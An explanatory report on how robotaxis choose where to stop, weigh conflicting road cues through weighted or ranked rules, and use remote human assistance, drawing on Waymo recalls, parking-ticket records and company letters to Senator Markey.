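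A fixed camera can collect much more evidence than a passing car. *Automatic Vision-Based Parking Slot Detection and Occupancy Classification* (2023) describes software that detects cars in images taken over a period and groups their positions. The software relies on drivers usually parking inside the bays to separate regular spaces from violations. A related method builds a heat map of where cars stand for a long time. On twelve sets of images from two public car-park datasets, its average precision reached 95.6% when a predicted space needed an overlap score of at least 25% with the true one, and 79.9% when it needed at least 50%. For a bay 2.5 metres wide, a prediction can be 1.5 metres too far to one side and still meet the looser standard, or 0.8 metres off and still meet the stricter one. Both standards are good enough for counting spaces but too loose for parking a car in one.

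The same idea works on streets with location data. Navarro-B., Gebert and Bielig (2021), in *On automatic extraction of on-street parking spaces using park-out events data*, used about two million records of where car-share vehicles in Berlin started their engines after being parked. They divided the map into cells five metres wide and marked those with more records than the local average. Bus stops and entrances to large buildings showed up as blanks. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on map features such as distance to the nearest junction. It correctly classified 91.6% of the records as legal or illegal parking.

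That figure is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "legal" would have been right 83.7% of the time. The tree still made about half as many errors as that would have. But Navarro-B. and colleagues trained and tested it on randomly divided records from one small neighbourhood, so the same stretch of kerb could appear in both sets. They also discarded stays under five minutes as too short to be valid parking, which would exclude nearly every robotaxi drop-off.

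Parked cars also show which way traffic flows, since drivers normally park facing the direction of travel. *Estimation and Navigation Methods with Limited Information for Autonomous Urban Driving* (2021) used this cue to infer which turns were possible at junctions. Its detector had a precision of 0.83 over 80 tests, so a robotaxi shouldn't enter a possible one-way street on that evidence alone.

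An empty space on a nearly full street may well be reserved. *Smart On-Street Parking* (2026) reports that spaces reserved for deliveries or disabled people are empty much more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the spaces on a street are reserved, and drivers fill 90% of the ordinary spaces but only 40% of the reserved ones. Then 40% of the empty spaces are reserved, and a vehicle that checked only whether a space was empty would often choose a reserved one.

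### A gap that blocks an exit

A robotaxi 4.7 metres long might find 7.5 metres of free kerb between two parked cars. The gap is 2.8 metres longer than the vehicle, enough for it to park with care. But if a driveway 3 metres wide opens onto the street inside the gap, with 2.5 metres of ordinary kerb on one side and 2 metres on the other, the robotaxi would cover part of the driveway wherever it stopped.

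In general, if the gap has length *G* and the driveway has width *D* and starts *a* metres into the gap, a car of length *L* can stop clear of the driveway only when

max(*a*, *G* − *a* − *D*) ≥ *L*

Even if the driveway were at the end of the gap, it would leave only 4.5 metres, which still wouldn't be enough. The gap is probably there because other drivers left the driveway clear, so a planner that looks for the longest free stretch of kerb will tend to find driveways.

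A stopped car can also block parked cars in a lot that has no driveway. If two rows of cars face each other across a 6-metre aisle, a robotaxi 1.86 metres wide that stops 0.3 metres from one row leaves over 3.8 metres for passing traffic, but the two or three cars directly beside it can't get out. This is a problem only if one of their drivers is ready to leave during the minute a passenger needs.

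### Kerbs, signs and hours

In California, a red kerb means no stopping, white is for passengers getting in and out, yellow is for loading, green is for short stays and blue is for disabled drivers. Paint can fade, and parked cars or leaves can hide it. Some restrictions apply even where the kerb is unpainted. California generally bans stopping within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of a fire hydrant. It makes an exception for a car with a licensed driver in the front seat who can move it at once, but a robotaxi has nobody in that seat.

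A parking sign applies to a stretch of road, so a vehicle has to work out where the rule holds as well as recognise the sign. The dataset in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs signs with the rules they impose. One sign bans parking on all campus roads, and a vehicle that passes it at the gate has to keep following the rule until it leaves. Other signs apply in the direction of an arrow or at certain hours. If a no-stopping rule begins at 4 p.m., a three-minute stop that starts at 3:58 becomes illegal before it ends.

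Developers can store these rules in a map, but someone has to collect them. *Crowd Sourcing based Active Learning Approach for Parking Sign Recognition* (2018) describes a company that had built a map of San Francisco's parking rules by hand. When the researchers cut street panoramas into tiles to train a sign detector, fewer than 5% of the tiles contained a parking sign.

*ParkSense* (Hu and Li, 2026) proposes using a VLM to search stored satellite and street images for building entrances and legal parking zones. The model would run while the car waits at a red light or moves slowly through traffic. It takes 4 to 8 seconds to answer, which is acceptable when the stop is still minutes away. The vehicle would still have to check the kerb on arrival, because the city may have repainted it since the images were taken.

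### Whether the vehicle ahead is parked

An autonomous vehicle looking for a place to stop, or driving down a street, also has to work out why other vehicles are standing still. The table lists the main possible reasons.

| The vehicle ahead is | Useful cues | Likely result if the ADS misjudges it |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at the kerb | Lights off, empty driver's seat, in line with other parked cars | Waits behind a car that won't move |
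| Double-parked | Hazard lights, parked cars beside it, open boot, clear road ahead | Blocks the lane behind it |
| Queuing | Brake lights, red signal, more stopped cars ahead | Pulls out past the queue, perhaps into oncoming traffic |
| Giving way to a pedestrian | Crossing nearby, recent braking, clear road ahead | Overtakes and may hit the pedestrian |
| About to leave | Someone getting in, lights coming on, front wheels turning | Passes just as the car pulls out |

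Each cue can mislead. A van driver may leave the lights on during a delivery, and a driver in a queue may switch on the hazard lights to warn traffic behind.

Researchers often judge whether a vehicle is parked by how long it has been still. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) treats an object as parked if its speed stays at or below 0.5 m/s for two seconds, it moves no more than a metre and it is within 1.5 metres of a lane. A car at a red light would seem to meet all three conditions. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025), which uses a fixed camera, sets the threshold at 150 frames, or five seconds at 30 frames a second. *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (2025) prompts a vision-language model to separate parked from moving vehicles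 by comparing their positions in three frames, which leaves no category for waiting vehicles.

A simple model shows how little a few seconds reveal. Suppose 70% of the cars that stop in a traffic lane are queuing, for 20 seconds on average, and 30% are double-parked, for five minutes on average. If both kinds of stop end at random times, the chance that a car still standing after *t* seconds is double-parked is

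*P* = 0.3*e*^(−*t*/300) / (0.3*e*^(−*t*/300) + 0.7*e*^(−*t*/20))

This gives 32% after two seconds, 41% after ten and 88% after a minute. By then the robotaxi has blocked the lane for a minute, so it needs the other cues. A green light and a clear road beyond the stopped car indicate much sooner that a queue is unlikely.

But the same evidence also fits a driver who has stopped for a pedestrian. In a training example from *DriveFoundry* (2026), an SUV is in the next lane at a red light. If the SUV doesn't move when the light turns green, it may be hiding a pedestrian, so the ADS should pass slowly enough to stop for anyone who might step out. Waymo encountered more of these situations when it expanded to San Francisco and Phoenix, where double-parked vehicles were more common than in its earlier territory. It added test scenarios for them, including one in which a person jumps from the back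 of a double-parked lorry, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

In a car park, a stationary car may be waiting for the same space. In *ParkPredict*, Shen, Batkovic and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict which space a driver would take in a simulated lot. The top guess was right about 85% of the time, and the right space was nearly always among the top three. The parking policy in *SEG-Parking* (2025) responds to the other car's behaviour. In one demonstration it began to park because the other car was waiting, and in another it let the other car finish first. These two episodes were selected, so they don't show how reliably the policy behaves this way.

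### Picking up and dropping off

For a short stop, the robotaxi has to balance the passenger's walk against the delay to others. Suppose it blocks a lane that carries *q* vehicles a minute, for *T* minutes, and nobody can pass. The vehicles that arrive during the stop wait half of that time on average, so the total delay is about

*qT*²/2

If ten vehicles a minute arrive behind a robotaxi stopped in the lane, a one-minute stop causes 5 vehicle-minutes of delay and a three-minute stop causes 45. The actual delay is higher because the queue takes time to clear. A robotaxi should therefore be much less likely to stop in the lane if the passenger hasn't come outside yet.

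Fixed pick-up points avoid many bad stops but make people walk. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained about this, and one described a robotaxi that stopped 30 to 50 metres past the drop-off point. Some services claimed to allow stops anywhere, but the chosen points often didn't suit the surroundings. Another participant said passengers can't ask the car to move forward a bit. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, lets a waiting passenger adjust the stopping point slightly by dragging it on a phone screen.

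Spoken requests could give passengers more control. *VLN-AVP* (2026) describes a valet-parking system that accepts commands such as "park near the elevator entrance of level B2". The system splits the command into the level and the entrance, and a VLM then repeatedly chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The passenger knows which entrance is useful, but the system still has to determine whether stopping there would block it.

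### Parking tickets

City records are the best public data on where robotaxis stop illegally. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Fines since January 2025 totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

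Fleet growth explains part of the increase. Waymo had over 300 vehicles in the city in 2024, by Carscoops' count, and over 800 in the whole Bay Area by August 2025. That is roughly two tickets per vehicle in 2024 and five in 2025. Each vehicle may also have given more rides. There is no public count of stops in the city, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate the share that led to a ticket. Officers miss most short stops, so tickets undercount violations.

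Waymo accounted for only 0.05% of San Francisco's parking fines in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Last Year Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Got 589 Parking Tickets in San Francisco*. At the current pace, its share would rise to about 0.6% if the city's total hasn't changed. Human drivers in the city constantly block the road while they wait for food or a friend, according to a Gazetteer SF commentary, *Waymo’s double parking problem is our double parking problem*.

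The most common violation since January 2025 was stopping in a stand reserved for a particular type of vehicle, such as tour buses, with 2,038 tickets. Obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes were also among the most common. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 tickets, and an address two blocks away accounted for 369.

Austin's records have a similar cluster. In *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, Popa (2026) reports 83 citations since 2024, 64 of them involving tow-away zones, and argues that the whole fleet is repeating one software error. That is plausible, though the city may also patrol tow-away zones more closely than other kerbs.

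*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that someone filmed a Waymo driving through San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windscreen. A human driver would have learned from the ticket that the spot was illegal. Waymo says it pays its tickets and keeps improving its choice of parking locations. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that the fines are too small to change the company's behaviour. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send robotaxi companies notices of noncompliance for moving violations, but not for parking.

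### Whether an illegal stop can be the safest

Waymo's spokesman said in a statement quoted by NewsNation that many of the citations occurred during the few minutes of a pick-up or drop-off, when its cars take "the safest action available". According to The Washington Times (2025), the company says a robotaxi may use a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a distant spot.

This is clearly right in some cases. A passenger with a walking stick is safer getting out at an empty bus stop than in a lane of 35 mph traffic. But the safety of people outside the car has to count too. Stopping in a bike lane may be safest for the passenger but force a cyclist into traffic, and the robotaxi can usually drive round the block and try again. A longer walk is mostly an inconvenience, unless the passenger is frail or the street is dangerous.

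In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor was seeking fines for autonomous vehicles that obstruct emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Some of those blockages come from vehicles that can't continue rather than from drop-offs. Still, the driver of a double-parked delivery van can run back and move it when a fire engine arrives, while a robotaxi has to recognise the problem by itself or wait for help.

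The ticket records also fit the defence poorly. Street cleaning accounted for 138 of the 589 tickets in 2024, and according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*, cars get some tickets while they wait. A car with no passenger on board has much less reason to choose a forbidden kerb. The 577 tickets at one address are even harder to explain as difficult judgements, because Waymo could move that pick-up point on its map. Waymo's logs should show how long each ticketed car stood there, whether anyone was getting in or out, and which other places the planner rejected.

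## Deciding which cue takes priority

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the event, which led Waymo to recall 3,791 systems.

The car detected the danger but still did the wrong thing. Continuing can also be reasonable, since a car that stops on a fast road may cause a rear-end collision and most water on roads is shallow. Waymo didn't explain in its filing how the software weighed these reasons against the risk of deep water.

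An ADS constantly has to rank cues that call for different actions, such as a row of cones and a braking car, or an officer's wave and a red light. If it ranks them wrongly, it can take the wrong action even if its sensors and perception are perfect.

### Weighted sums and ordered rules

A weighted planner scores each candidate path *x* on everything its designers want to avoid, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

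*J*(*x*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙrₙ*(*x*)

The planner adds up weighted penalties for each possible path, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Every consideration counts, and developers can tune the weights by hand or learn them from human driving. However, because every violation has a finite penalty, the planner will break an important rule if doing so avoids enough smaller penalties.

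In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method on its cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that equals zero when the car complies fully and grows as the violation gets worse. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly. A rule about hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to them. No path is ruled out completely, because the car still has to choose the least bad option when all of them are bad.

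Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* with

*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*),

there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* with

*r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*)

When the rules form a single list, the planner compares paths on the top rule and uses the next one only to break a tie. Developers can also leave two rules unranked, which gives the planner some freedom, or give them the same rank and combine them with weights.

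In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. They also had a planner pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping in lane ranked above leaving a wide gap, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. With the order reversed, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

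### Entering a closed lane to avoid a lesser hazard

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any company's code. A car is driving in the only open lane of a freeway, beside a lane closed with cones. A strip of tyre tread lies ahead. Driving over it might damage the car but would be unlikely to hurt anyone. The car has detected the tread, the cones and the closure. It can brake and drive over the tread, or pass between the cones and spend six seconds in the closed lane. No workers are in view.

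| Rule, from highest to lowest | Weight | Stay in lane | Use closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with people or vehicles | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds in a closed lane | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Hitting debris | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Braking beyond a comfortable level, in m/s² | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 46 | 30 |

The weighted planner enters the closed lane because the total for entering is 30, less than the 46 for staying where it is. An ordered planner compares collisions first and finds a tie. It then compares time in the closed lane, which is zero seconds if it stays and six if it enters, so it stays without considering the debris.

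A developer could raise the weight on the closed lane from 5 to 8. Six seconds there would then have a penalty of 48, and the weighted planner would stay in its lane too. But a four-second detour would have a penalty of only 32, and the car would go between the cones again. A weight of 12 would prevent that, until another minor hazard raised the penalty for staying.

Uncertain recognition has the same effect as a low weight. Suppose the weight is 10, but the car is only 50% sure that the lane is closed. The expected penalty for using it is 0.5 × 10 × 6 = 30, as before, so the car enters. An engineer who saw only the car's path couldn't tell whether the software gave the closure too little weight or wasn't confident enough that the lane was closed.

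### Getting stuck behind a higher rule

A strict order can fail in the opposite way. In another invented example, a van breaks down in the only open lane of a city street, beside a coned-off lane that is empty and in full view. An autonomous car could get past the van by driving in the closed lane for three seconds at walking pace. Most human drivers would probably look carefully and do that.

Passing the van would put the car in the closed lane for three seconds, and waiting would keep it out, so the ordered planner waits. Delay ranks lower and can only break ties, so the planner would still wait after an hour. A weighted planner with a penalty of 5 units per second in the closed lane and 0.5 per second of waiting would pass the van if the expected wait exceeded 30 seconds. The closed-lane weight of 5, which was too low on the freeway, works well here. A weight of 12 would raise the threshold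 to 72 seconds.

Censi and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by ranking a blocked path as worse than leaving the lane. If a developer ranked a blocked path as worse than entering a closed lane, the car would get past the van. But it would also drive into the works wherever cones closed the whole road, because stopping at the cones would also count as a blocked path. The developer could add a higher-ranked rule against exceeding walking pace in a closed lane, and another that prefers turning round, but each added rule needs a place in the order.

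NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that it would take about 200 to cover Massachusetts or Singapore fully, including one against scaring farm animals. These would be sorted into about a dozen groups, ordered by priority. A dozen groups make 66 pairs to rank, and Censi and colleagues consider it settled only that human safety comes first.

Strict ordering also works badly with small probabilities. A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a car has to act before it knows the outcome. If its top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, it must take a path that lowers that chance by one in a billion, however long the delay. Developers therefore need a threshold below which they treat a risk as zero. A car that stopped at a 1% chance of deep water would stop at many puddles, while one that stopped only at 50% would drive into some floods. Choosing the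 threshold means trading safety against delay, which the strict order was supposed to avoid.

The order can also reflect a controversial value judgement. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision. The planner swerved into the opposite lane when all collisions counted equally, because the car had more distance to slow down there. But when avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though it would hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed.

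Many people would object to a car that accepts a harder crash to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues argue that rules about safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's June 2026 recall, 26E035, covers 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems. Waymo issued it after its vehicles entered freeway construction zones 13 times, in two ways.

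Six of the incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to Waymo's 17 June filing with NHTSA, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Ranking the cues better would not have helped, because the cars had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars learned of and responded to closures.

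The other seven were the Bay Area cases on 18 May in which vehicles entered between cones. Waymo attributed these to wrong priorities "and/or" failed recognition, but did not name the hazards its software had ranked above the construction zone.

The filing also says that the cars may drive "at speed" once inside. One plausible reason is that a closed lane often has no traffic, so a planner that hasn't registered the closure will treat it as a clear road. That would fit the Highway 101 passenger's account of the car speeding up after it passed the cones.

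Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. The June filing described the remedy only in general terms, but an amended version that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July lists three main software changes:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones
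- higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards
- lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone

The change in speed is a useful safeguard because the car doesn't have to be certain that it is in a construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 25 mph removes about 85% of the car's kinetic energy and makes a collision with a worker or a digger less likely and less severe. The software update also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo changed its operations too, to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for a car that has entered one.

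According to the amended filing, Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the cars were returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, for customers who had joined an interest list. The simplest explanation for the different dates is that the cars drove without public passengers in June and public rides resumed in July, but this is an inference because the filing doesn't specify who was in the cars in June.

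Waymo said in July that it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. More closed-lane incidents followed in October and November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued another recall because, in what it called unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and that it was still developing a remedy. The June changes weren't enough, but the new incidents could have come from poor recognition, poor ranking of cues or both.

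### The stopped school bus

The school-bus recall gives clearer evidence of a ranking error, because the cars had responded correctly to the bus at first. In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. The recall covers 3,067 systems.

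Waymo's software also has features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. In some cars, the ADS then calculated that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

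This was a failure of intent inference. A bus with its red lights flashing and its arm out stays where it is while children get on or off, so a car waiting in front of it isn't holding it up. Waymo hasn't explained what caused the new prediction method's error. The method may have given too much weight to the vehicles' positions, since a bus at the kerb with a car stopped near its front can look as if it is waiting to pull out.

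An invented example shows how a change in prediction can expose an old fault in the ranking. Suppose a planner charges 20 units for blocking a priority vehicle and 8 for passing a stopped school bus. If the car estimates a probability *p* that it is blocking the bus, it drives on when

20*p* > 8, or *p* > 0.4

With the old prediction method, *p* is 0.1, so the penalty for waiting is 2 units and the car waits. With the new one, *p* is 0.6, so the penalty is 12 units and the car drives past the bus, even though no engineer has changed the weights. The penalty for passing a school bus was always too low, but this had no effect while the estimate of *p* stayed small.

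Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

After the fix, the ADS in effect ranks staying still for a school bus with its signals on above moving out of another vehicle's way. This protects against more than the original error, because the car should now stay put even if it wrongly infers that it is blocking the bus. The fix depends on the car recognising the signals, though, and would not correct the same mistaken inference around other vehicles. A later incident, in Austin in January 2026, also involved a remote worker, and in November NHTSA began examining whether the recall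 had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### When a fixed rule works

Developers could respond to these cases by giving the car fixed rules, such as never driving between cones or never passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The argument for a fixed rule is strong for school buses, because their signals are designed to be easy to see, exceptions are rare, and waiting too long usually does little harm.

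How well a fixed rule works depends mainly on how common its exceptions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10 for waiting when the car should go and 200 for going when it should wait, and that a system deciding case by case is wrong 1% of the time. If a car should pass a stopped school bus in only one case in 1,000, a fixed rule to wait is far better, with an average penalty of 0.01 per encounter compared with about 2 for deciding case by case.

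At a red light with an officer directing traffic, the exception to obeying the light might apply half the time. The average loss is then 5 units under a fixed rule to obey the light and about 1.05 under judgement. A developer could write a more specific rule that puts the officer above the light, but the car would still have to recognise the officer and work out who the officer is waving to.

Even the school-bus rule has exceptions. For example, police may wave traffic past a bus that has broken down with its stop arm out. A sensible order of priority would be to follow the officer's direction first, then stay stopped for the bus, then keep out of the way of other vehicles. The car should pass the bus if an officer clearly signals it to, but never because of a guess about what the bus driver wants.

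A rule against entering coned-off lanes is harder to get right. It would have prevented the Bay Area entries only if the cars had recognised the closures, and it would not have helped the cars in Phoenix that missed the signs. It would also be wrong when a worker moves a cone and waves traffic through the gap. The rule should have almost no exceptions on freeways, where a mistake can put a car among workers at high speed, but it can allow more on city streets when a car is moving at walking pace with a clear view.

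Waymo first tried to keep its cars away from flooded roads. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and limited driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. The limits proved insufficient within weeks. SFist reported that in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

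## Asking a remote human for help

An ADS that can't determine which cue to follow can request help from a person. In remote assistance, a human elsewhere answers a query from the vehicle or suggests a path while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. Much of the public information about both comes from letters that seven US companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how their remote staff work.

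### One request from start to finish

Suppose a lorry is blocking a robotaxi's lane beside a row of cones. The robotaxi can pass only by crossing a solid line, and it can't determine whether the lorry is about to leave.

The software triggers a request when, for example, it has low confidence about the scene or no path satisfies the rules. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of a trigger for the company's driverless lorries. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars may ask even when they could confidently proceed, as an extra check. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, stops safely before asking.

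The car then sends a request with a view of the scene and sometimes a proposed plan. Waymo routes the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Agents at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions.

The ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits. If the lorry drives off, the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies.

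The agent can reply with a single word or a path. In this case, the agent might confirm that the lorry is parked and suggest a route around it. Motional's agents can approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Agents at May Mobility, a Michigan company, can authorise moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

Next, the ADS checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect. Waymo cites a video in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The agent then suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did.

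If the remote human doesn't answer, the automated driving system (ADS) should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked at the roadside. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway. Motional may send staff to the car if nobody can solve the problem remotely.

This fallback is weak for the robotaxi behind the lorry, because it has already stopped in a live lane and may be unable to reach the kerb. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith would class a system as Level 4, which needs no human to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies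 on a human as the fallback.

### Advice and remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive a car. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or a field worker. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Operators can also nudge a car forwards or backwards.

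Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Prompting a car this way is close to driving it, so remote assistance and remote driving overlap more than the companies' descriptions suggest.

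Network delay matters much more when the remote human drives the car than when they only assist it. Tesla gave Markey no delay figures, but Motional reported 300 milliseconds for information to reach its agents and 80 for their input to reach the car. With those delays and a human reaction time of 0.7 seconds, a car at 10 mph would travel about 4.8 metres before a remote driver's braking took effect, compared with about 3.1 metres for a driver in the seat. In remote assistance, the onboard software brakes for a child who runs into the road, so network delay doesn't add to that distance.

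### What the seven companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with figures from follow-up messages, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's delays are medians.

| Company | Where agents work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 | No |
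| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

Markey's office argues that every millisecond can count when a vehicle needs guidance in a dangerous situation. This argument is persuasive for remote driving but much weaker for remote assistance. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous in remote driving, but it acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's overseas agents add a tenth of a second each way to an exchange that already takes several seconds, mostly because a person has to look at the scene and answer.

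The wait for a free agent can be far longer than the network delay. Markey asked about this wait too, and Waymo replied that the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds".

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility said such numbers aren't comparable between companies. Motional did say that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Its cars have probably become better at getting round obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

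Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often remote agents answer its cars' requests for help. Waymo says it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds and all 70 agents work without a pause, they would give 8,400 answers an hour, or about 1.4 million a week. Spread over four million miles a week, that is one answer every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, since agents have idle time and some of their work is checking whether cabins are clean. But this estimate is too rough to show whether the true rate is closer to one answer every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

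About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. It is the only one of the seven companies with a substantial share of agents who lack a US licence. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test. The objection is reasonable, but a US licence is also a limited safeguard, because an agent licensed in Michigan may be advising a car in Texas.

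Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's staff actively work for just under seven hours per shift and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. It had earlier assessed Waymo's programme for emergency crews. Waymo hasn't published how often its agents give a wrong answer.

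### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used video to help reconstruct what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

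An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus, using the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

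Waymo had finished installing the school-bus fix from recall 25E084 two months earlier. The fix changed the car's priorities, which probably couldn't help once the car was treating the signals as off.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have had a poor view or inferred from the passing cars that the bus wasn't loading. The wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and a hurried agent could answer one part without checking the other.

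Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US licence probably explains the agent's mistake, though Markey's office asks about both. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the school bus's stop arms were still out when the car set off.

### Whether an answer can decide the outcome

The companies defend remote assistance mainly by saying that agents only advise the vehicle, which can reject their advice. Zoox wrote in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office considers the Austin event evidence against such assurances.

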